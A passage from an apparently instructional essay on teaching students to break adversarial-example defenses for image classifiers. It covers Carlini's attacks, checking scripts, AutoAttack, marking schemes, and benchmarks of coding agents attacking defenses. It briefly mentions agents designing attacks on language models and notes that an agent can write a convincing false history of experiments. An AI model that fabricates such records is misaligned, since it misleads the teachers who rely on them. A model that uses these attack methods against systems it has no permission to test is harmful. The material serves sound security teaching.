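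Carlini did not try to beat the published attack for the first 59 of the 148 minutes. The first break then took about a quarter of an hour. He spent most of the remaining time turning a detector that was slightly worse than guessing into one that was almost always wrong.

Carlini (2020) describes the same break in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, which presents two attacks and their results. The first combines a loss for the classifier with a loss for the detector, multiplied by a weight. According to a footnote, a weight of 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. Shan and colleagues had already tried a loss of the same form without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why theirs had failed. A student who read only the formula might not realize that getting the attack to work was harder than thinking of the loss.

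The second attack avoids the weight. If the classifier still gets the picture right, the attack takes a step to fool it. Otherwise, it takes a step to evade the detector. These steps can undo each other, so Carlini removes from the classifier's gradient, g, the part that lies along the detector's gradient, d:

g − d · (g · d) / ‖d‖²

With g = (3, 1) and d = (2, 0), this gives (0, 1). The step still helps fool the classifier and, if small enough, leaves the detector's score unchanged. The printed formula divides by ‖g‖ ‖d‖ instead, which gives about (1.1, 1) and would make the picture more suspicious to the detector. Anyone rebuilding the attack from the paper should use the version above.

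This broke only the baseline defense. Shan and colleagues saw the attack before their final version appeared and added randomness and more layers, but Carlini didn't test these changes. The next year, four people at UC Berkeley worked with Carlini on *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), which develops the same idea further. They attacked a version of the defense that ignores a random set of neurons. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean pictures, their targeted attack succeeded every time, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. Because they had converted the model to another library, they sent their pictures to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the pictures evaded detection.

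### What is different for a student

Carlini says that breaking a defense is often mechanical and that two and a half hours is fairly typical. This may be true for someone who had broken more than 30 published defenses by 2024. A beginner will need far longer, and much of that time won't go into the attack. Jabary spent most of the thesis building a system that could run experiments reliably with limited memory, and had to discard many experiments and much of the software. A teacher can remove some of this work by supplying a running defense and a tested PGD implementation, which would replace most of the first hour of Carlini's session.

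The recording can also help students decide what to do when an attack stalls. Carlini didn't move on to a new idea until the old attack had reproduced the published result, and kept the code simple enough to see which change helped. Students can copy both habits. They can also log the settings and result of every attack they try, because failed attacks will be hard to remember when they write the report.

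Experience also affects how long a person keeps trying. Carlini knew when he started on Sabre that its published figures were impossible, so there had to be something to find. A student whose attack leaves 45% accuracy often can't tell whether the next idea will halve that figure or whether the defense is that robust.

That uncertainty makes it tempting to accept the first dramatic result. That temptation may have contributed to the mistake with Ensemble everything everywhere, since experienced attackers had come to expect near-zero accuracy. Students should check a sudden success as carefully as a failure, starting with the largest change the attack made to any pixel.

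Students who want to attack an unbroken defense can look for one at the next big security conference. In the post about Sabre, Carlini offers to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a new adversarial example defense from one of the four leading conferences and sends in the attack before he puts his own online.

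## Judging and marking the result

Anyone can check whether an attack worked if the student hands in the altered pictures. Carlini and colleagues scored AI agents this way in *AutoAdvExBench*. Each agent received 1,000 pictures and had to return an altered version of each. The score depended only on the defended model's accuracy on the altered pictures, so the agents could use any method and make any number of failed attempts. With this rule, a teacher can verify an attack without running or reading the student's code.

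### Checking a submission

The checking script should use the teacher's own copies of the defense and the pictures, because a student may have removed part of the defense to get useful gradients and forgotten to put it back. It works like this:

1. Load the original and submitted pictures, and confirm that their number and sizes match.
2. Confirm that every submitted pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and within ε of the original. A tolerance of one millionth allows for rounding in the computer's arithmetic.
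3. Run the complete defense on both sets of pictures, with the published weights.
4. Record for each picture whether the label was right before and after the attack.

If a picture fails the second step, the script should count it as unbroken. It should accept a picture only when every pixel passes, instead of rejecting it when some pixel fails. The two rules differ when a pixel's value is "not a number", which is how a computer stores the result of dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another comes out false. The script would therefore never find a picture full of such values to be over the budget, so the second rule would accept it, and its label would be meaningless.

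Running the model on the original images measures how many errors it makes without an attack. Across the defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*, returning every image unchanged leaves 85.8% accuracy, so about 14% of the images would look like successful attacks.

The script should run a randomized defense several times, using random numbers that the student couldn't have known. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works but not the state of its random number generator. The script should average the accuracy over, say, ten runs, rather than count a picture as broken if any one run gets it wrong. If a defense mislabels each clean picture 5% of the time by chance, that rule would count 40% of the pictures as broken without any attack.

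### What counts as a break

The script produces an accuracy, and the teacher has to decide how low it must be. The easiest criterion to meet is an accuracy below the published one. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced the AutoAttack suite, tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found a lower accuracy than published in all but two cases. A student could therefore meet this criterion for many defenses by downloading and running AutoAttack.

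*AutoAdvExBench* counts an attack as successful if it leaves less than half of the clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest this cutoff only when a single number is unavoidable, and they prefer to show the accuracy of every defense. Two adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard show that the cutoff is arbitrary. The one by Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, which is just over half. Another, from a paper on adversarial training with less computation, has 86.11% and 41.47%, so it would count as broken despite being almost as robust.

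The most informative comparison is with the same network under attack without the defense. Tramèr and colleagues reduced most of the thirteen defenses they attacked to such a baseline and didn't aim for 0% accuracy. If the underlying network is adversarially trained, the baseline may be 50% or 60%, and an attack that reduces accuracy to that level shows that the defense adds nothing.

The three criteria can give conflicting results. The table shows their results for three of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each of these defenses alters the image before classifying it.

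| Defense | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Network alone | Below claim? | Below half of clean? | Down to network alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online Adversarial Purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | Yes | Yes | No |

For most purposes, the "half" criterion gives the wrong result for the first and last rows. It passes the hedge defense, which made its network slightly worse, and fails the only one of the three defenses that seems to have added much robustness.

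The baseline has to be reasonable, though. Croce and colleagues found that a defense called AID-purifier raised a network's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% on a dataset of photographed house numbers. But the network was unusually weak, and they got over 40% on the same data with standard adversarial training.

A course can reasonably require every group to at least bring the defense's accuracy clearly below the claimed figure, and to report the network's accuracy without the defense. How much of the claimed improvement is left then matters more than whether the defense is "broken".

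### How many pictures are enough

If an attack leaves a share p of n pictures correctly classified, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The sampling errors in earlier sections are about half as wide, because they are single standard errors.

| Pictures | 95% interval at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | ±24.5 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

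The formula fails at the extremes. If none of 200 pictures survives the attack, it gives an interval of zero width, although the true survival rate could easily be 1%. A better upper limit in that case is 3/n, where n is the number of pictures, which gives 1.5%.

One course seems to have measured clean accuracy on only 16 pictures. LAMSADE's *Result table* (2025), from a computer science laboratory at Paris-Dauphine University, ranks defenses that master's students submitted, and almost all of its clean accuracies are multiples of 6.25%, or one sixteenth. Nine of the 13 student entries have nearly the same total score under attack as the course's base model, so they are probably that model with no working defense added yet. Yet their clean accuracies range from 43.75% to 68.75%. The top entry has 62.5% clean accuracy and over 70% under both of the course's PGD attacks. If these were measured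 on the same pictures, this would point to a faulty attack, but with only 16 clean pictures it may be chance.

Comparing two attacks on the same pictures takes fewer pictures than the table suggests. Suppose attack A leaves 100 of 200 pictures correctly classified and attack B leaves 92, so their intervals overlap almost completely. If B breaks every picture that A breaks and eight more, B is almost certainly the better attack, because all eight differences would favor the same attack by chance less than 1% of the time. But if B breaks 48 pictures that A missed and misses 40 that A broke, the same gap of eight could easily be due to chance.

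These intervals cover only the choice of pictures, and a better attack could still lower the result.

### Combining attacks picture by picture

In the second case, A and B are about equally good, but only 52 of the 200 pictures survive both. A real attacker could try both attacks on each picture and keep whichever works, so the defense's accuracy is at most 26%.

Suppose one attack leaves 40 of 100 pictures correctly classified and another leaves 35. If 20 pictures survive both, the robust accuracy to report is 20%. With only the two totals, it could be anywhere from 0% to 35%, so the script has to save a result for each picture. In their evaluation guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share of pictures that survive every attack. Many papers instead report the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is never lower than that share.

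According to the guide, combining attacks often lowers accuracy only slightly more than the strongest single attack does. When Croce and colleagues tested the hedge defense, two attacks reduced its accuracy to 54.1% and 45.8% separately, and to 45.2% together. The gain is larger when the attacks fail for different reasons, so students should combine attacks that work differently, such as one that follows gradients and one that doesn't.

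With a randomized defense, every extra attack is another chance to succeed by chance alone. So the script should choose one altered picture for each original, then test the chosen pictures with new random numbers.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack combines four attacks in this way. Each one runs only on the pictures that survived the attacks before it.

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best picture so far.
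- Auto-PGD with a second loss aims at each of the nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces each wrong label.
- Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The second loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio, solves the problem that defensive distillation caused. In its untargeted form, it subtracts the highest wrong label's raw score from the right label's, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, where 10 belongs to the right label, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5, so scaling up the scores can't hide the network's gradients.

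AutoAttack doesn't require users to choose any settings, so it is easy to run and hard to weaken by accident. The paper that introduced it recommends it as "the minimal test for any new defense" but says it isn't the ultimate attack.

*RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to rank models and excludes those that the suite can't test reasonably well: models whose gradients are mostly zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimization while they classify. It also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop is one sign of masked gradients.

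Even with these restrictions, the leaderboard needs a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. By that measure, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the best CIFAR-100 model has 42.66%. The highest AutoAttack score, the 75.28% mentioned at the start, belongs to a model with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside the network. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered that model's accuracy to 73.10%. The table uses RobustBench figures to compare this model and three similar entries with the networks they build on.

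| Add-on and dataset | Network alone, best attack | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, top network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four add-ons seem to help by one to five points under AutoAttack, but each leaves the network slightly less robust than before under the best known attack. A student who used only AutoAttack to mark these defenses would therefore misjudge all of them.

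Some researchers also shorten the suite to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. The models in that paper can still be compared with each other because they were all tested the same way. But a report of "accuracy under AutoAttack" is incomplete unless it says which attacks ran and on how many images.

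### Defenses that the suite overrates

Against a dummy-class defense, a standard attack can optimize the wrong objective. For ten classes, the network has twenty outputs, one for each real label and one for each label's dummy twin. Training pushes adversarial pictures of dogs toward "dummy dog", which the defense then reports as "dog".

Suppose a picture of a dog has scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "dummy dog" and 1 for "cat". An ordinary attack lowers "dog" to 2, and "dummy dog" rises to 6. The attack's loss compares "dog" with the highest other score, so 2 against 6 counts as a clear success, but the defense still outputs "dog". To fool the defense, the attack has to get "cat" above both "dog" and "dummy dog".

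*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* lowers both scores at once and puts more weight on whichever is higher. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training combined with dummy classes.

| Adversarial training with dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
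| Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

Against the first defense, the new attack took at most three steps to beat the result AutoAttack reached after 4,900, so running AutoAttack for longer wouldn't have helped. A student who had read how the defense turns twenty outputs into ten labels could have seen that AutoAttack was using the wrong loss.

The nine defenses that Croce and colleagues examined run an optimization for every picture, either to clean it or to adjust the network, which makes them 2 to 518 times slower than the network alone. Many of the designers therefore attacked only the network and tested the resulting pictures on the full defense. But AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, so if the network is already robust, the full defense is tested mostly on clean pictures.

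This explains an odd result in one of the papers, where AutoAttack left 67.79% accuracy and a single simpler attack left 63.83%. Croce and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with a version of Auto-PGD that keeps its best attempt for each picture, and got 63.9%. Attacking the whole defense with BPDA and EOT left 58.4%, a point less than the network had alone. SODEF, an add-on in the leaderboard table, is another of the nine. Added to a TRADES network with 53.9% accuracy, it seemed to raise accuracy to 60.9% on AutoAttack's pictures, but accuracy fell to 52.2% on Auto-PGD's.

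Students should submit their best attempt for every picture, even if they think it failed. A picture that didn't fool their copy of the model may still fool the full defense, while an unchanged original almost never will.

Sometimes reasoning is enough to see that a high score can't be right. Another of the nine, the anti-adversary defense, changes each picture to make the network more confident in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, so it can rarely correct a mistake. Its paper reported 79.2% accuracy. Croce and colleagues attacked the network using only its final label, and accuracy was 66.6% both with the defense and without it.

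Four of the nine defenses made their networks less robust, and the most effective attack differed from case to case. A student should therefore run AutoAttack early and report the result. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to show that the defense fails, while high accuracy only gives the student's own attack a baseline to beat.

### When the attack fails

If a group's best attack leaves 45% accuracy on 1,000 pictures, the group can report that accuracy under this attack is between 42% and 48%, so the true robust accuracy is probably no higher than 48%. This result doesn't show that the defense is robust, because a better attack might leave 5%.

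The group can still earn most of the marks by showing that it searched well. Good evidence of this includes a run with twice as many steps that gives the same accuracy, and a test on planted adversarial examples like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues. The guide by Carlini and colleagues also recommends trying any new attack on a defense that others have already broken. If a group writes its own EOT code and can't break a randomized defense with a known break, its failure on a new defense is very weak evidence that the new defense is robust. A log of what the group tried and why also helps, because it shows whether each attempt followed from the last.

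The control defense shows whether the group's basic attack works. TRADES keeps 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the group's PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 54%, the code is probably sound, but if accuracy stays at 65%, the group should fix its code before drawing other conclusions. A good result on TRADES doesn't show that the group has dealt with whatever is special about its own target, so the group also needs the test on a similar broken defense.

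RobustBench also lists a small network that can serve as a control because its robust accuracy is almost exactly known. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, but a mathematical proof shows that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. AutoAttack lowers it to 32.64%, so no attack can lower it by more than another 0.4 points. If the teacher keeps a list of the pictures that the proof covers, a submission that "breaks" one of them must contain a mistake, such as a change that exceeds the budget. This also makes the network a good test of the checking script.

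### A marking scheme

The scheme below is a suggestion and doesn't come from an existing course. It gives a fifth of the marks to the final accuracy.

| Part | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the claim | 15 | Clean and robust accuracy match the paper, or the group explains the difference |
| Diagnosis | 30 | The group says why the original attack got its result, and backs this with an experiment that could have proved it wrong |
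| Strength of the attack | 20 | The attack has converged, works on a similar broken defense and gives a sensible result on the control |
| Final accuracy | 20 | The script confirms the submission, and the result is close to the best known |
| Report | 15 | Another group could repeat the work, and the conclusion claims no more than the evidence supports |

Final accuracy could be worth 20 marks, with ten for any valid submission that beats the original attack and ten based on how far the group got from the claimed accuracy to the best known result. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the claimed accuracy under attack was 80%, and the best known attack reduces it to 30%. A group that reduces it to 45% has covered 35 of the 50 points and gets seven of the second ten marks. This doesn't work for a control, where the two figures are nearly equal, so the teacher could instead give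 all 20 marks for coming within two points of the known accuracy.

Diagnosis gets the most marks because students can use it again on another defense. It is also harder to copy than an attack. The teacher can check it in a five-minute conversation by asking the group to predict the effect of a change, such as removing the filter or doubling the noise, and then running that experiment. This check fits well with Swarthmore's rule that students must be able to explain every line they submit.

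The marking scheme shouldn't become a list of tests to tick off. Carlini and colleagues warn against using their own checklist that way, since some tests don't apply to some defenses. A group that gives a good reason for skipping a test should lose no marks.

Marking by leaderboard, as National Taiwan University does with its accuracy thresholds, takes almost no staff time, and students can't argue for a better score. It suits the early exercises, where the task is to get PGD working. It works less well for a published defense, because a group can reach the top with code it found online, and the leaderboard can't distinguish between groups that all reduce accuracy to 0%. Groups with better graphics cards also have an advantage, and Cinà and colleagues name uneven computing budgets as one reason that published evaluations of attacks are unreliable. The most serious drawback is that a leaderboard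 gives no credit for correctly concluding that a control is robust.

A leaderboard for defenses, such as the one at LAMSADE, also rewards gradient masking if its attacks never change, because a student can rise in the ranking by making PGD fail. One remedy is to add a second round in which students attack each other's entries. A teacher who wants both kinds of marking could run a live leaderboard for practice and use the scheme above for the grade.

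### Permission and disclosure

Under a rule at Swarthmore College, students may attack only models, datasets and live systems that they own or have written permission to test. According to the syllabus, testing live services without permission, including public language model interfaces, can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. For a published defense, the teacher should also check the license of the code and weights. Testing whether the same pictures fool a commercial service is a separate project and needs the company's permission.

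A class report doesn't have to go to anyone outside the course, but students who want to publish a break should write to the defense's authors first. Tramèr and colleagues did this before submitting their paper, and offered code or adversarial examples so that the authors could check the results. All twelve groups that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

Writing to a defense's authors is a courtesy, but it also protects the students, because the authors know their defense best and may spot a missing component or a wrong setting. When the re-evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere exceeded its budget, one of the defense's authors found the mistake. A useful message includes the altered pictures, the originals and the checking script, so that the authors can confirm the result in minutes without running a student's attack code.

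## What coding agents change

A script that checks altered pictures can confirm that an attack works, but it can't show whether a student or an AI agent wrote it. An agent here is a language model that can read and write files, run code and choose its next action based on the results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents a task very close to this assignment. The benchmark contains the 24 rewritten defenses from Google's self-study course and 51 implementations from research code. These are the shares the agents broke in the version published in July 2025.

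| Agent | Rewritten defenses | Defenses in research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The ensemble presumably counts as breaking a defense if any of its agents broke it. By mid-2025, agents could already do most of the exercises in Google's course, which were written for people. Opus 4 was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.5 at these exercises, but it broke more than twice as many defenses in research code.

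Messy code explains only part of the difference between the two columns. The two sets also contain different defenses, and some of the 51 are robust enough that no attack is likely to count as a break. To break a defense, an agent has to bring accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. TRADES has 85.4% clean accuracy in the benchmark, so the threshold is 42.7%, but AutoAttack lowers accuracy only to about 53%. One agent brought TRADES down to 57.2%, which the benchmark counted as a failure, although it would be a decent result for a student's PGD.

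### How the agent worked and where it got stuck

In an earlier preprint of the paper, Carlini and colleagues gave three models each defense's paper and code and asked them to write an attack. None of the models broke any defense, even with eight attempts. When the models could run and correct their code for 30 rounds, they broke three defenses between them.

Dividing the work into the four steps from Google's course, from running the defense to PGD, helped much more. The agent could also use a tool to check whether it had finished each step. The preprint reports how many of the 51 research implementations Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through at each step.

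| Step | Completed | Usual reason for failing at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense | 31 | Complicated image processing that the agent couldn't convert into a usable form |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | A component with no obvious smooth version |
| FGSM | 13 | A gradient that wasn't zero but pointed in a useless direction |
| PGD | 11 | Masked gradients that the agent never worked out how to fix |

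Carlini and colleagues warn that success at the middle steps is partly subjective, since "usefully differentiable" isn't precisely defined. Still, half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had computed any gradient. Some of these failures were avoidable. For a few randomized defenses, the agent had written a correct version but failed to identify it as correct because its outputs didn't exactly match the original's.

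One failure at the FGSM step would make a good exam question. The agent put all the non-differentiable code in a block and wrote a custom gradient for it that returned the sum of the input pixels. The program ran and the gradient wasn't zero, but unlike a good BPDA substitute, the sum of the pixels is unrelated to how the filter's output changes.

The older Sonnet 3.5 got 15 implementations running and broke six of them. Sonnet 3.7 got 31 running and broke 11, a slightly lower share, although the additional implementations were probably harder to break. Most of Sonnet 3.7's advantage therefore came from handling research code better, and it may not have been better at designing attacks.

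No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

The preprint also gives results for individual defenses, including several from earlier sections. The table shows the lowest accuracy any agent reached for each defense.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
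|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% |
| Mixup Inference, one of three implementations | 93.4% | 1.9% |
| Sabre, first version | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| Sabre, second version | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Sabre, third version | 87.9% | 18.6% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.2% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% |

A student with one of these agents could have handed in a working attack on k-Winners-Take-All, one of the targets suggested earlier, without understanding why the defense's gradients are useless. No agent managed to break the second version of Sabre, which appears to be the one with the undocumented rounding step. Carlini got past that step by adding one line of BPDA.

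### Where students are likely to get stuck

Nobody seems to have published similar counts for students, so this comparison is a guess. The first step should be much less of an obstacle for students. It nearly disappears if the teacher supplies a running defense, and otherwise a student can install the old library or ask for help. A student who sees an error about a missing function will probably look up the right version of the manual eventually, instead of calling more functions that don't exist.

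Making the defense differentiable is probably hard for both students and agents. Students have to recognize that a step has no useful gradient and choose a substitute, and many will have learned about BPDA only the week before. The masking tests should help them at the last two steps, where the 2025 agent often kept using a bad gradient. But students have deadlines, and I expect many to stop at the first accuracy that looks believable.

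### What has changed since 2025

All of these models are now old, so the 2025 gap between rewritten and research code is a poor guide to what an agent can do today. There doesn't seem to be a published 2026 score on this benchmark, so it's hard to say how much of the gap remains.

Work on related tasks suggests that agents now do more than run standard attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents designed attacks on language models, and these attacks beat more than 30 existing methods. The agents mostly recombined and tuned those methods, and they did much worse without a library of earlier methods to start from. Image defenses are a different target, but students attacking them also spend much of their time combining and tuning known attacks. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), agents test medical models, but the main gradient-based test is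 FGSM. That task is less demanding than this assignment, so the results show little about how well agents handle adaptive attacks.

A teacher can learn more by running a current agent on the assignment before handing it out. In the preprint, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Prices have changed, but a trial on four targets should still cost little for an assignment that takes students two weeks. It makes sense to run the agent once with only the assignment text and once with the four steps spelled out, because spelling them out made a large difference in 2025. If the agent succeeds with the assignment text alone, good work done at home is very weak evidence of the student's own ability.

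### What a submission still shows

Teachers should already assume that coding agents can break the rewritten defenses. A valid set of altered pictures shows that the attack works, but no longer shows that the student did the work. The same is true of the code and, to a large extent, the written report. The exercises are still good practice, just as arithmetic is for someone with a calculator, but they shouldn't carry many marks if students do them unsupervised.

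Swarthmore College's policy for its fall 2026 seminar requires students to be able to explain every line of their code and to put a short note at the top of each submission saying which AI tools they used and how. They may use the tools for explanation, understanding and checking grammar, but they may not paste a model's output as their own writing or use AI to generate text for presentations or the final report. The college treats undisclosed or unedited AI output as a violation of academic integrity.

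The rule about explaining every line is the most useful part of the policy because a teacher can test it. Disclosure depends on honesty, and the students a teacher most needs to hear from have the least reason to disclose. The policy describes AI as a study aid and requires students' code to be their own, but it leaves unclear whether code that an agent wrote and a student then studied carefully counts as the student's own.

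The grading probably does as much as the policy to discourage students from relying on agents. Labs, which students can finish at home, count for 30% of the grade, and the final project for 20%. The other half comes from quizzes during lab periods (20%), paper presentations (20%) and participation (10%). Each presentation lasts 15 minutes and is followed by ten minutes of questions, which a student who let an agent do all the labs would still have to answer in person. But the syllabus doesn't list an oral examination on the code, so how well the policy works depends on whether anyone asks students about their code.

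### Ways to redesign the assignment

Nobody seems to have compared different versions of this assignment, so the arguments below are mostly judgment.

The simplest change is to assign original research code, which is closer to real work and was much harder for agents in 2025. I wouldn't rely on it for long, because Sonnet 3.7 was already much better at the step that made research code difficult. Picking an especially messy program to stop agents also makes life harder for students who don't use one. They lose days to installation problems that may take a student with a good agent an hour. Original code is worth assigning if the course is meant to teach students to read it, but it's a poor way to stop them from using agents.

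New defenses, or altered versions of old ones, keep students from copying a published attack, but this may have made little difference with early agents. When Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper describing the attack on a defense, the agents' success rate didn't improve significantly. The researchers concluded that the models weren't yet good enough to use the paper. Current models probably are, and the agents in *Claudini* clearly benefited from earlier work, so assigning an unbroken defense may hinder agents more now than it did then. It still won't stop an agent that can work out the attack itself. The teacher also has to test each new target before assigning it.

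An oral examination, like the five-minute conversation in the marking scheme, gives the best evidence of what a student understands. A student who knows only that the agent's code worked will have trouble with the second or third question, but one who used an agent and then learned how the attack works may do well. That seems fine to me if the course allowed the agent.

The main drawback of oral exams is the staff time they take. Examining 60 students for ten minutes each takes ten hours, plus preparation. Examining 20 groups for five minutes each takes less than two hours, but one strong member can answer for the whole group. Some students explain things badly under pressure or in a second language, so it helps to let them point at the code, sketch a plot or run a small test instead of only talking.

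Dated lab notes take less effort. Students write down what they expect before each experiment, then what happened and what they'll try next. This is useful even without agents, since people tend to remember having predicted the result. The notes are weak proof of authorship, because an agent can write a convincing history of failed experiments, and an honest student's notes may be a mess. I'd give them few marks and use them to choose questions for the oral examination. Handwritten notes from a supervised lab are better evidence, but they only cover the work done there.

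The remaining option is to allow agents and mark students on how well they audit the attack. Students must check whether the attack stays within the budget, runs the complete defense, has converged and follows a useful gradient. Researchers who use agents increasingly have to do the same. Auditing also gives the tests from earlier sections a clear purpose, because an agent's code can look tidy and still contain a made-up gradient.

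A teacher doesn't need to generate all the material. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides logs of the benchmark attacks, which visitors can filter by defense, model and whether the attack succeeded. Students could start with the attempts on TRADES and Ensemble everything everywhere, neither of which counts as a break. The attack on TRADES ended within about four points of the defense's accuracy under AutoAttack, while the corrected re-evaluation of a simpler version of Ensemble everything everywhere left that version at 11% accuracy. Without looking up the answer, students would say which failed attack they believe is evidence of a robust defense and name the experiment that would change their minds.

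A student who has never written PGD won't know what to look for when auditing an agent's work, and will probably accept the agent's own account of it. Students can also ask a second agent to do the audit. Their budgets for agents may differ widely, so the course should give everyone the same agent, with a spending limit, and keep its logs.

I think it's best for students to write FGSM and PGD themselves in supervised labs, since the code is short enough to finish there. They can then use the course's agent on a defense in its original code, and the teacher can briefly examine each student on the result. The marking scheme in the previous section would need one change. Its 20 marks for final accuracy would now mostly measure the agent, so I'd keep five for a valid submission and move the other 15 to an experiment whose result the student predicts and explains in front of the teacher.

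## What the record of broken defenses shows

A student can't tell from breaking one defense whether the mistake in its original test was common. The best evidence comes from four surveys, published between 2017 and 2020, that each re-tested around ten defenses. They show clearly why published tests go wrong, but are a poor guide to how often this happens.

### Four surveys

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose one, so the choice didn't depend on which looked weak. Some were second networks trained to recognize adversarial pictures, while others looked for unusual statistics or blurred the input. They began with a strong attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their papers had suggested. They then designed attacks for each detector and got past all ten. Five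 detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of these detectors gives a digit classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trains the network to use it. It caught 98.5% of the pictures made to fool the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and their changes to the pictures were only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool the original.

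The next survey covered ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference that had accepted 13 papers on defenses. Athalye and colleagues tested nine of them, leaving out four, including two that offered mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, under the threat models used in the original papers. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks.

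Defense-GAN was the one partially broken defense. It replaces each picture of a digit with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them. The real version's search is imperfect and often returns a different picture, which is apparently why the best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

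By 2020, researchers were testing their defenses more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in the 2017 survey to a third in 2018 and nearly all of the thirteen they studied. Their case studies describe three papers without such a test, so "nearly all" slightly overstates the share. Their attacks still reduced the robustness of all thirteen below what had been claimed. They also reported on every defense they had selected, whatever the result.

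The fourth survey, *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020), tested whether nine recent defenses would at least stop an attacker who can't see the weights. Each defense combined different methods. The strongest attacker in the survey uses the defense to label the pictures it was trained on, trains a substitute network on those labels, and attacks the substitute in six standard ways. The survey compared the defense's accuracy on the resulting pictures with an undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. If the undefended network gets 40% right and the defended one 60%, the defense has gained 20 points.

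Seven of the nine defenses that Mahmood and colleagues tested gained less than 25 points over an undefended network. The possible gain depends on the attack. If the undefended network already gets 80% right, no defense can gain more than 20 points, so the result is weaker than it may sound. Mahmood and colleagues say they don't aim to call any defense broken. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked four of these nine among their thirteen, so adding up the surveys counts some defenses twice.

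### Claims and results

The table gives results for eight defenses from the 2018 and 2020 surveys, with the main fault in each original test.

| Defense | Data and budget | Claimed accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | ImageNet, smallest budget in the paper | over 60% | 0% | No usable gradient |
| Error-correcting codes (many small classifiers) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic |
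| Ensemble Diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| EMPIR (three networks vote) | CIFAR-10, 0.1 claimed, 0.031 re-evaluated | 13.5% | 1.5% | No adaptive attack |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 32% | Randomness not averaged out |
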